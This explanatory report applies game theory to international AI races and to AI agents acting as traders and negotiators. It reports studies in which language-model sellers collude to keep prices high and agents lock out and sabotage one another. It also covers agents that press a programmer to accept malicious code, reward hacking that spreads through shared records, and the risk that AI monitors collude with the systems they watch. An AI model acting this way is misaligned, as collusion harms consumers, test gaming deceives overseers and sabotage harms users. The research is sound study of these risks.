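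When the groups knew both the threshold and the loss, eight out of ten reached the threshold. When only the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten did. In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and all suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. Where only the threshold was uncertain, the students pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but bought 7.7.

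The students' incentives explain the difference. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who buys none saves about €5 but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group's total is in that range, each additional expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back. The buyer therefore pays €1 for a benefit of €0.20, although the group gains €2.

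By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a prediction of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 20 chips wide or more, but 40% of groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

Better information may help even if it arrives late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round version of the game. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then learned halfway through that it was between $108 and $132. If the threshold had been $120, 70% of these groups would have avoided the catastrophe, compared with 30% of groups that got no warning. The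 difference wasn't statistically significant, with only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten warned groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

Nobody knows to within 10% how capable an AI system must be before it becomes uncontrollable. These experiments suggest that governments could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, but would struggle if they disagreed about where the danger begins. A treaty can partly avoid the problem by setting its own threshold, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run, and penalising any state that crosses it. The true danger point would remain unknown, but each government would know exactly how to avoid the penalty. Two states should also tolerate more uncertainty than ten students, because each bears half of their joint loss instead of a tenth.

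### Whether a close race is more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing state is. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better.

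A simplified version shows the laggard's choice. Suppose its loss is 1 if there is a disaster and 0.6 if it loses the race, which is certain if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a 39% chance of winning and a 50% chance of still losing the race. Its expected loss from deploying is 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.41, which is less than the 0.6 from waiting, so it deploys. If its loss from losing the race were only 0.2, deploying would be slightly worse (0.21) than waiting. With that loss back at 0.6 and the same risk of disaster, it would also wait if weaker technology gave it only a 4% chance of winning.

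If the laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful system that it understood better, perhaps with a 1% chance of disaster. Closing the gap therefore lowers the risk if the laggard is hostile and capable enough to gamble, but raises it if the laggard would otherwise have waited, because the laggard then has a system worth deploying.

Making a technology safer can also raise the risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, both states deploy the most powerful version they have if its chance of disaster is below about 17%. If the chance is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is behind. Research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made the technology much safer. The case for waiting is weaker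 when the rivals are very hostile, since they may already be deploying their riskiest systems.

Each side's beliefs about the gap also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Proof that the United States was far ahead might have prevented some of this buildup.

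When rivals are close in capability, proof that one of them has succeeded can start a race. The United States was already close to launching a satellite when Sputnik went up in October 1957, and it sped up and launched its own four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the theory but do not prove it, because South Africa's neighbours might not have been able to build a bomb even if they had known about the weapons.

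Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's system, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state's own caution then protects it less, so each is less cautious.

### Why the size of the catastrophe may not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan describes a "suicide region", in which two countries each rush to deploy a system even though both expect a net loss from deploying it. Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of working safely. If it works, the first country to deploy gets a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both lose 100.

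The country that deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.8V − 20 − 10, and the country that lets its rival go first has an expected payoff of −20. Because the expected loss of 20 occurs either way, going first is better whenever V is above 12.5. But going first has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 37.5, and the two countries' combined expected payoff is positive only when V is above 62.5. If V is between 12.5 and 37.5, each country deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by letting the other go first.

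If the damage from failure doubles to 200, the bottom of this region stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 62.5. A nuclear standoff works differently, because a country that holds back can expect to survive. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more that country gains by holding back.

Distrust makes the problem worse. If each country thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, each would rather deploy first for any prize above zero. Sharing the prize helps. If the country that went second were guaranteed 40% of it, going first would be worthwhile only if the prize, V, were above 62.5, which is also the point above which the two countries gain overall.

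The result depends on each country being certain that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If there is instead a 50% chance that the rival would also hold back, waiting has an expected loss of 10 instead of 20, and going first is worthwhile only when V is above 25. Doubling the damage raises that threshold to 37.5, so the size of the catastrophe affects the decision again. Tan argues that a serious accident short of a catastrophe wouldn't slow the race by itself, because the expected damage cancels out. It could slow the race if it also convinced each government that the other had become more cautious.

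Inspections can produce that confidence early in a race, but Tan warns that they may undermine it near the end, because a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system at once. This is another reason to guarantee the loser a share of the prize before anyone gets close.

### When a moratorium serves both states

Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two states to prefer pausing to racing. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, so its safety level s is 0.85. Pausing means developing slowly enough to be safe, so a state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one of the two still eventually builds superintelligence.

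Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and σ the uncertainty about how far capability decides the race. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With Δ and σ both at 0.1, the leader wins with probability 0.73 if both states race or both pause. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ), which is e^1.5, or about 4.5. The leader therefore wins with probability 0.92 if it alone races and 0.38 if only the laggard does.

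Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. The table gives each state's expected payoff when C is 3.5, with the leader's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| Leader races | 0.30, −0.41 | 0.10, −0.30 |

It is an equilibrium for both states to pause, and also for both to race, so this is a stag hunt, though an asymmetric one. The leader should pause if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the laggard will, while the laggard needs to be at least 63% sure that the leader will pause. Assurance from the leader therefore matters most, and the leader could provide it by, for example, opening its data centres to inspection first.

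Other values of C can change the result. If the leader pauses, the laggard prefers to pause only when C is at least 2.79. If the laggard races, the leader prefers to race unless C is above 4.31. Both therefore race below 2.79 and pause above 4.31, and either outcome is stable in between. A government would keep racing despite the 15% risk if it thought losing control of AI was only twice as bad as a safe win was good.

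The formulas also show how the size of the lead matters.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. At C = 3, two states with a gap of 0.1 could agree to pause, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard would race alone. The chance of catastrophe would then be 5.7%, compared with 15% if both raced.

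Lowering the stakes helps more reliably. With a gap of 0.1, a joint pause would become possible at C = 1.65 instead of 2.79 if the loser received 30% of the winner's prize. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one way to do this, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons similarly get help with civilian nuclear power.

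The model probably makes a pause look too easy in one respect. The leader accepts a pause partly because it still has a 73% chance of winning. A lasting ban would remove that chance, so the leader would have to fear the catastrophe more before agreeing to one. The model also assumes that both governments accept the 15% risk and the value of C, but in practice they may disagree about both.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

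States may be able to restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage is likely to work. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 50 to a state and a sabotaged one is worth −20. The bid is unattractive only if the chance of sabotage succeeding is above 71%. To succeed, a rival would have to discover the project in time, know which data centres to hit, and do more than delay the work by a few weeks. Sabotage also has to happen before the project finishes, whereas nuclear retaliation can follow an attack. If AI speeds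 up AI research, the rival has less time to act.

The rival must also be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose losing the race would reduce its payoff by 50, while bombing data centres carries a 20% chance of a war that would reduce it by 300. The expected loss from attacking is 60, which is more than the loss from losing the race, so the threat isn't credible. A covert cyberattack is less likely to start a war, so it is easier to threaten, but it would probably achieve less. A government that did consider an attack worthwhile would have reason to strike early, when it was least sure what the other state was doing.

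Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement, but it could help to enforce one. A treaty that defined a forbidden project and gave inspectors access would make violations easier to recognise, and the threat of sabotage would give the treaty a penalty that no court can provide. The treaty would also reduce the danger of an attack on a permitted project.

### What the American lead can buy

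The AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing the American frontier leave open how long the United States can slow down before China catches up. However much American developers slow down, the extra time they gain for safety work before then can't exceed their lead. Suppose they are nine months ahead and cut their speed in half while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 18 months, during which the Americans make nine months' progress, so they gain nine months. If they instead cut their speed to a quarter, China catches up after 12 months, during which they make three months' progress, so they again gain nine.

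This supports Lifland's case for a deal between states if making AI very safe would take many years. If it would take only six months, a domestic slowdown could be enough. The limit is also less strict if China depends on copying American models, because slowing American development would then slow China too.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to lengthen its lead. The gap looks widest in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

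Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap in computing power between the two countries, which can also differ from the gap in capability. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only about six months behind the leading models in August. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, learn from American models or rent computing power abroad. If the lead in capability is about six months, the leader has about six months for safety work.

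The models differ on whether lengthening the lead is wise. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a longer lead can reduce the risk if no agreement is possible, but it also makes the laggard less willing to join an agreement. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a longer lead is dangerous if it leaves China hostile and still capable enough to gamble, but safer if it leaves China too far behind to try.

In Barrett's theory, trade restrictions bring countries into a treaty only if joining ends the restrictions. A country that can't buy chips whether or not it agrees to slow down has no reason to agree. The United States could instead offer to sell chips for data centres that international inspectors monitor, and stop selling them after a breach. It would give up some of its lead but gain a penalty it could impose without a court. The offer would have to come before China can make enough good chips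 of its own, since after that it would be worth little.

No single model fits the relationship between the United States and China. Tan's race between identical players fits least well while one side has far more computing power and the other can still hope to catch up. The prisoner's dilemma fits only if each government would race even against a rival that had paused. Roussel and colleagues' model of an unequal race seems the most useful, because its result depends on the size of the lead and on how much each government fears catastrophe. With the model's numbers, a modest lead makes a joint pause possible if both governments think losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

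The two governments have agreed on AI before, but on a much easier issue. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither was eager to hand over that decision, so they gave up little by making the promise, as Barrett's theory would predict of an agreement that rivals reach readily. The promise doesn't show that they would accept a limit on the speed of AI development, because both would have to give up much more and each would need to verify the other's compliance.

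## Predicting how AI agents behave as buyers, sellers and negotiators

Companies and governments increasingly let AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for them. An analyst who knows what a company wants can't assume its agent will pursue exactly that. Some standard results about markets also change when thousands of traders are copies of one model, or when traders can read each other's code.

### When the rational-actor model fits

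Economists usually assume that people have stable preferences and choose the option that best satisfies them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, see some reason to treat AI agents the same way. Developers build agents to optimise, and in some experiments language models have made consistent choices about risk and time. Other researchers dispute that the models' preferences are stable.

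The larger problem is that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising. A developer can't specify a reward for every situation, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers every event. Nor can the developer read an agent's goals from hundreds of billions of parameters. Hadfield and Koh cite an AI model that researchers had trained to write insecure code, which also began suggesting that users who complained about their spouses hire an assassin. The rational-actor model is therefore more reliable for a narrow task with a measurable result, such as setting one price to maximise profit, than for an open-ended one.

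Copies of a model create a different problem because they can all make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh explain that shopping agents' mistakes barely distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose a million people ask agents to choose between two equally good printers. If the agents err independently, about half choose each one. If they are all copies of a model that slightly favours whichever printer is listed first, nearly all may choose that one, and its maker can raise the price.

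Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how similarly copies can behave. When 30 agents started work on a shared software project, 18 gave their part exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Such similarity affects estimates of risk. If 1,000 independent traders each have a 1% chance of making a certain error on a given day, about ten make it each day. If 1,000 copies share the same information, they may have the same average error rate but all avoid the error for months and then all make it at once. A market that can absorb ten errors a day may not be able to absorb a thousand.

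Owners can also shape an agent's preferences to gain an advantage in bargaining. Suppose a buyer and a seller can share a gain of $100, and each gives its agent either moderate or tough instructions. Two moderate agents split the money equally. A tough agent gets $70 from a moderate one, and two tough agents fail to agree and get nothing. This is a game of chicken, and in the equilibrium where both owners randomise, each chooses tough instructions 40% of the time and 16% of negotiations fail. People have long sent tough negotiators, but Hadfield and Koh point out that an owner can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely, which could lead to a race to the bottom.

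### How learning sellers come to punish price cuts

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to do this without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which means that they estimated the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updated their estimates after every round. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Larger price cuts brought larger punishments, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs Quickly Learn to Collude* (2019).

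A small example shows why such punishments work. Two sellers each charge High or Low. Each earns 10 a round if both charge High and 6 if both charge Low. If only one charges Low, it earns 13 and the other earns 3. Both sellers use a program that charges High if the two prices matched in the last round and Low if they differed.

A seller that cuts its price gains 3 immediately. In the next round both sellers charge Low, so it earns 6 instead of 10, and after that both return to High. If income in the next round is worth 95% as much as income now, that loss of 4 is equivalent to losing 3.8 now, which is more than the seller gained. The punishment is also in the punisher's interest, because a seller that expects its rival to charge Low earns 6 by doing the same and only 3 by charging High.

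The programs need no built-in game theory to arrive at a rule like this. They try prices at random while learning. If a rival never reacts, a program earns more by cutting its price, and prices fall. If the rival does react, the program earns less after each cut and learns to cut less often.

Research cited by Hadfield and Koh suggests that high prices may also arise because programs stop exploring too soon and reject low prices before discovering how profitable they are. An investigator can test which explanation applies by forcing one program to cut its price. If the other responds with a temporary price war, it has learned to punish price cuts. If it ignores the cut, a better program could undercut it and take its customers.

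### Language models as sellers

Economists doubted that firms would rely on Q-learning programs, because the programs need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether pre-trained language models would also collude. They first checked that OpenAI's GPT-4 could find the most profitable price when it had no competitor. Then they had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and its own notes, and its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, and the agents couldn't communicate.

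Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried. In one set, they told the agent not to undermine profitability, and in the other they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The first set led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

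In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found a similar result. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that most experiments use two identical sellers. They told some agents to care about long-run profit and others only about short-run profit, hid one seller's past prices from the other, and added more sellers. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

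| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 36% |
| Two patient, one with less data on its rival | 7% | 42% |
| Three patient | 36% | – |
| Four patient | 11% | – |
| Five patient | 3% | – |
| Two patient, told to avoid collusion | – | −29% |

"Fragile" fairly describes the DeepSeek results, but GPT-5-mini kept prices at least 36% above the competitive level even when the sellers differed. A difference in model size did not protect customers either. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and prices settled 21% above the competitive level.

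Having more sellers may not be enough to prevent collusion either. Anthropic put between three and eight Claude agents in a similar market. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing software raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. This fits the idea that collusion needs similar sellers, but the study predates the use of language models to set prices. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have since adopted generative AI pricing tools.

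AI shopping agents won't necessarily protect buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which a platform and its sellers each learned to exploit the agents' biases. Without any agreement between them, the platform and sellers developed strategies that complemented each other and harmed consumers.

### Why competition law struggles

American cartel law requires evidence of an agreement, and two programs that have each learned to avoid price wars haven't made one. Their owners may not know that the software colludes. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into a cartel, it said it wouldn't.

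In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Prosecutors don't accept ignorance as an excuse, but they still have to prove an offence.

A law could penalise high prices directly, but then a court would have to know the competitive price. Fish and colleagues could calculate that price because they had written the demand formula, whereas a court would have to estimate it from data on costs and sales. If the estimates ranged from 1.30 to 1.80, the court couldn't rule that GPT-5.2's average price of 1.79 was too high.

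Regulating the instructions is also difficult, because small changes in wording have unexpected effects. In theory, sellers who care less about the future collude less. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, however, prices hardly changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a direct instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices almost down to cost. But a company that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether it had.

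### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs can exchange their code before they act, so each can inspect how the other makes decisions, which people who promise to cooperate can't do. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this exchange can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Take the earlier example of two developers. Each gets 50 if both are Careful and 40 if both are Fast. If only one is Fast, it gets 72 and the other gets 18. Each developer now submits a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both submit this one:

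*If the other program's text is identical to mine, be Careful. Otherwise, be Fast.*

The texts match, so both programs play Careful and each developer gets 50. If one developer submitted anything else, the other's program would play Fast, and the first developer could get at most 40. Neither gains by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Unlike cooperation in a repeated game, it doesn't depend on patience or on detecting cheating in time, because the punishment is already written into each program.

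The weakness is that the two programs' code must be identical. If one developer adds a harmless comment or writes the same rule in another programming language, both programs choose Fast. A program could allow for such differences by simulating its opponent and copying its choice, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to keep programs that simulate each other from running forever. With a small probability ε, the program chooses Careful without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, both eventually stop and choose Careful. At ε = 0.1, each runs an average of nine nested simulations. A developer that submitted an always-Fast program instead would get 72 with probability ε and 40 otherwise, for an average of 40 + 32ε.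 This is less than the 50 it would get if both were Careful, as long as ε is below about 0.31.

Programs can enforce bad bargains as easily as good ones. It is also an equilibrium for both developers to submit programs that always play Fast. A developer that commits first can also demand an unfair share. Suppose A's program plays Careful 80% of the time if B's program always plays Careful, and otherwise always plays Fast. If B complies, it gets 43.6 and A gets 54.4. If B refuses, it gets at most 40. This creates the same dangerous rush to commit first as in chicken.

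Real agents are also much harder to read than a two-line program. People can't tell from a neural network's parameters what it will do, its owner may add hidden instructions, and the code shown may not be the code that runs. Using copies of the same model doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment.

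Readable code could also help sellers keep prices high. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests studying how much agents should be able to see of one another if the aim is to encourage cooperation or discourage collusion.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, such as in a market. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind can worsen another. For example, a private channel that helps agents divide up work also helps sellers agree on prices.

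Anthropic found that groups of four agents could miscoordinate on a decision such as whom to hire. In its test, the facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

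To study conflict, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate one program into three programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote software that kept shutting down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. Every agent was following its user's instructions, which supports the warning from Hammond and colleagues that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict between agents.

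Anderson draws a similar conclusion from real cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one case, Anthropic's agents worked together while pressing a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. Testing agents one at a time could easily miss behaviour like this.

### Language models in games

The benchmark *GT-HarmBench*, from February 2026, measures how often language models reach the best joint result. It contains 1,535 short scenarios, generated with GPT-5.1 from entries in a database of AI risks. Each scenario has the structure of a standard game. In one, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models played the scenarios, each against a copy of itself.

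| Game | Best joint result |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| All scenarios | 61% |

Models varied widely around these averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. If the two played each other for the developers' payoffs, Claude's owner would usually get 18 and Grok's 72. When the researchers did pair different models, results fell by an average of six percentage points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A company choosing an agent might therefore prefer a less cooperative model, even if everyone would be better off with cooperative ones.

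The way a game was presented also affected the models' choices. When shown only the payoffs, without a story, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A model that cooperates in a story about weapons may therefore behave differently in a trading system that gives it only numbers. All fifteen models are about a year old or older, so their individual scores matter less now than the variation among them.

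In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared seven models with the people who had played the idealised AI race described earlier. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano looks human by this measure, but human choices depended mainly on what the opponent had just done, whereas no single factor strongly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices. The human players also varied much more. The researchers sorted the games into eleven patterns of play, and all eleven occurred among the humans, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. An analyst who used a language model to stand in for a population of companies would miss most of that variety.

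The instructions had a strong effect here too. In races with three to five players, some instructions described the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk. When GPT-5-nano was leading, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time with the most cautious descriptions and 63% with the boldest. This supports Hadfield and Koh's point that owners can choose their agents' preferences, at least crudely.

A sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model understood the game. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules of the race correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the table, some of which are far more capable. An analyst should check that an agent can calculate expected payoffs before interpreting its choices as a strategy.

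### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents see each other's work. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and only code that broke the rules could pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

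Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid had told team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this one sentence explained most of the difference. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

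Once an accepted cheat appeared in the team's shared record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. For one OpenAI model, seeing a single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%. If fifteen teammates saw that cheat, the increase would produce about eight additional cheats, so preventing the first one would avoid far more harm than it does directly.

Part of this is an ordinary incentive problem, since the test rejected honest work and accepted cheating. Agents could also learn how to cheat from the shared record, which may be why most of them copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Labels still affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

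Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating reached 30% after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat.

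### Comparing the remedies

Market design changes what agents gain from each action, so it can work even if nobody understands their reasoning. In the example with High and Low prices, a seller gains 3 by cutting its price and loses 3.8 from the punishment. If a platform sent more customers to the cheaper seller, so that undercutting earned 15 instead of 13, the seller would gain 5 and collusion would break down. Hiding prices from rivals for an extra round would also help, because the seller would gain 3 twice before a punishment that costs it about 3.6 in today's terms. But the platform would still have to show buyers the prices, and rivals could pose as buyers.

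Limits on shared pricing tools target the information that sellers pool. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, dealt with the use of competitors' private data. Keppo and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since prices fell when one seller had less data about the other. The limits don't address agents that collude using public prices, as the agents in Fish and colleagues' study did. They may also miss a danger Hadfield and Koh describe, in which a company sells agents to many competitors and attracts customers because its agents keep prices high. A competition authority could watch for this by measuring what share of a market uses the same supplier's agents.

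A lasting identity lets an agent build a reputation. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Suppose an agent gains 22 by breaking a deal, then loses 10 a month because nobody trusts it. If its owner can restart it under a new name, it keeps the gain and avoids the monthly loss. Registration that ties each agent to a legally responsible owner would remove the incentive to do this. So would a deposit above 22 that the owner forfeits if the agent breaks a deal, though honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

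Identifying an agent also helps a court determine whom to hold liable. If collusion earns a company an extra $22 million and the authorities catch one case in five, the penalty must exceed $110 million to deter it. A small company couldn't pay that, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Liability is even harder to assign when harm results from the combined actions of many agents rather than from any one of them. Hammond and colleagues list such cases among the topics that need research.

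*GT-HarmBench* tested several remedies by adding a description of each to the scenarios. A trusted mediator that recommended an action to each player raised the share of best joint results by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, models often drove straight on once they knew that the other player would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. The experiment tested only how models respond to descriptions of the remedies, so a real penalty might have a different effect.

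UK AISI wants researchers to find incentives that still work when an agent has options its designers never thought of. Economists have found that if an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, the contract with the best guaranteed result pays the worker a fixed share of the output. UK AISI points out that this result assumes the worker can't do anything catastrophic, such as sabotaging the company. An agent on a 10% share would gain from an action that added $1 million to output, even if the action carried a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage to other people.

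Some safety plans use one AI system to monitor another, and UK AISI asks how to stop the two from colluding. Vaid's experiments suggest that even an honest monitor may not be enough to prevent cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. That is close to the first-round rate in the team experiment, so the rejected examples may have added little. But agents in the other experiments did copy rejected cheats, so it would be worth testing whether removing them from the shared record slows the spread of cheating.
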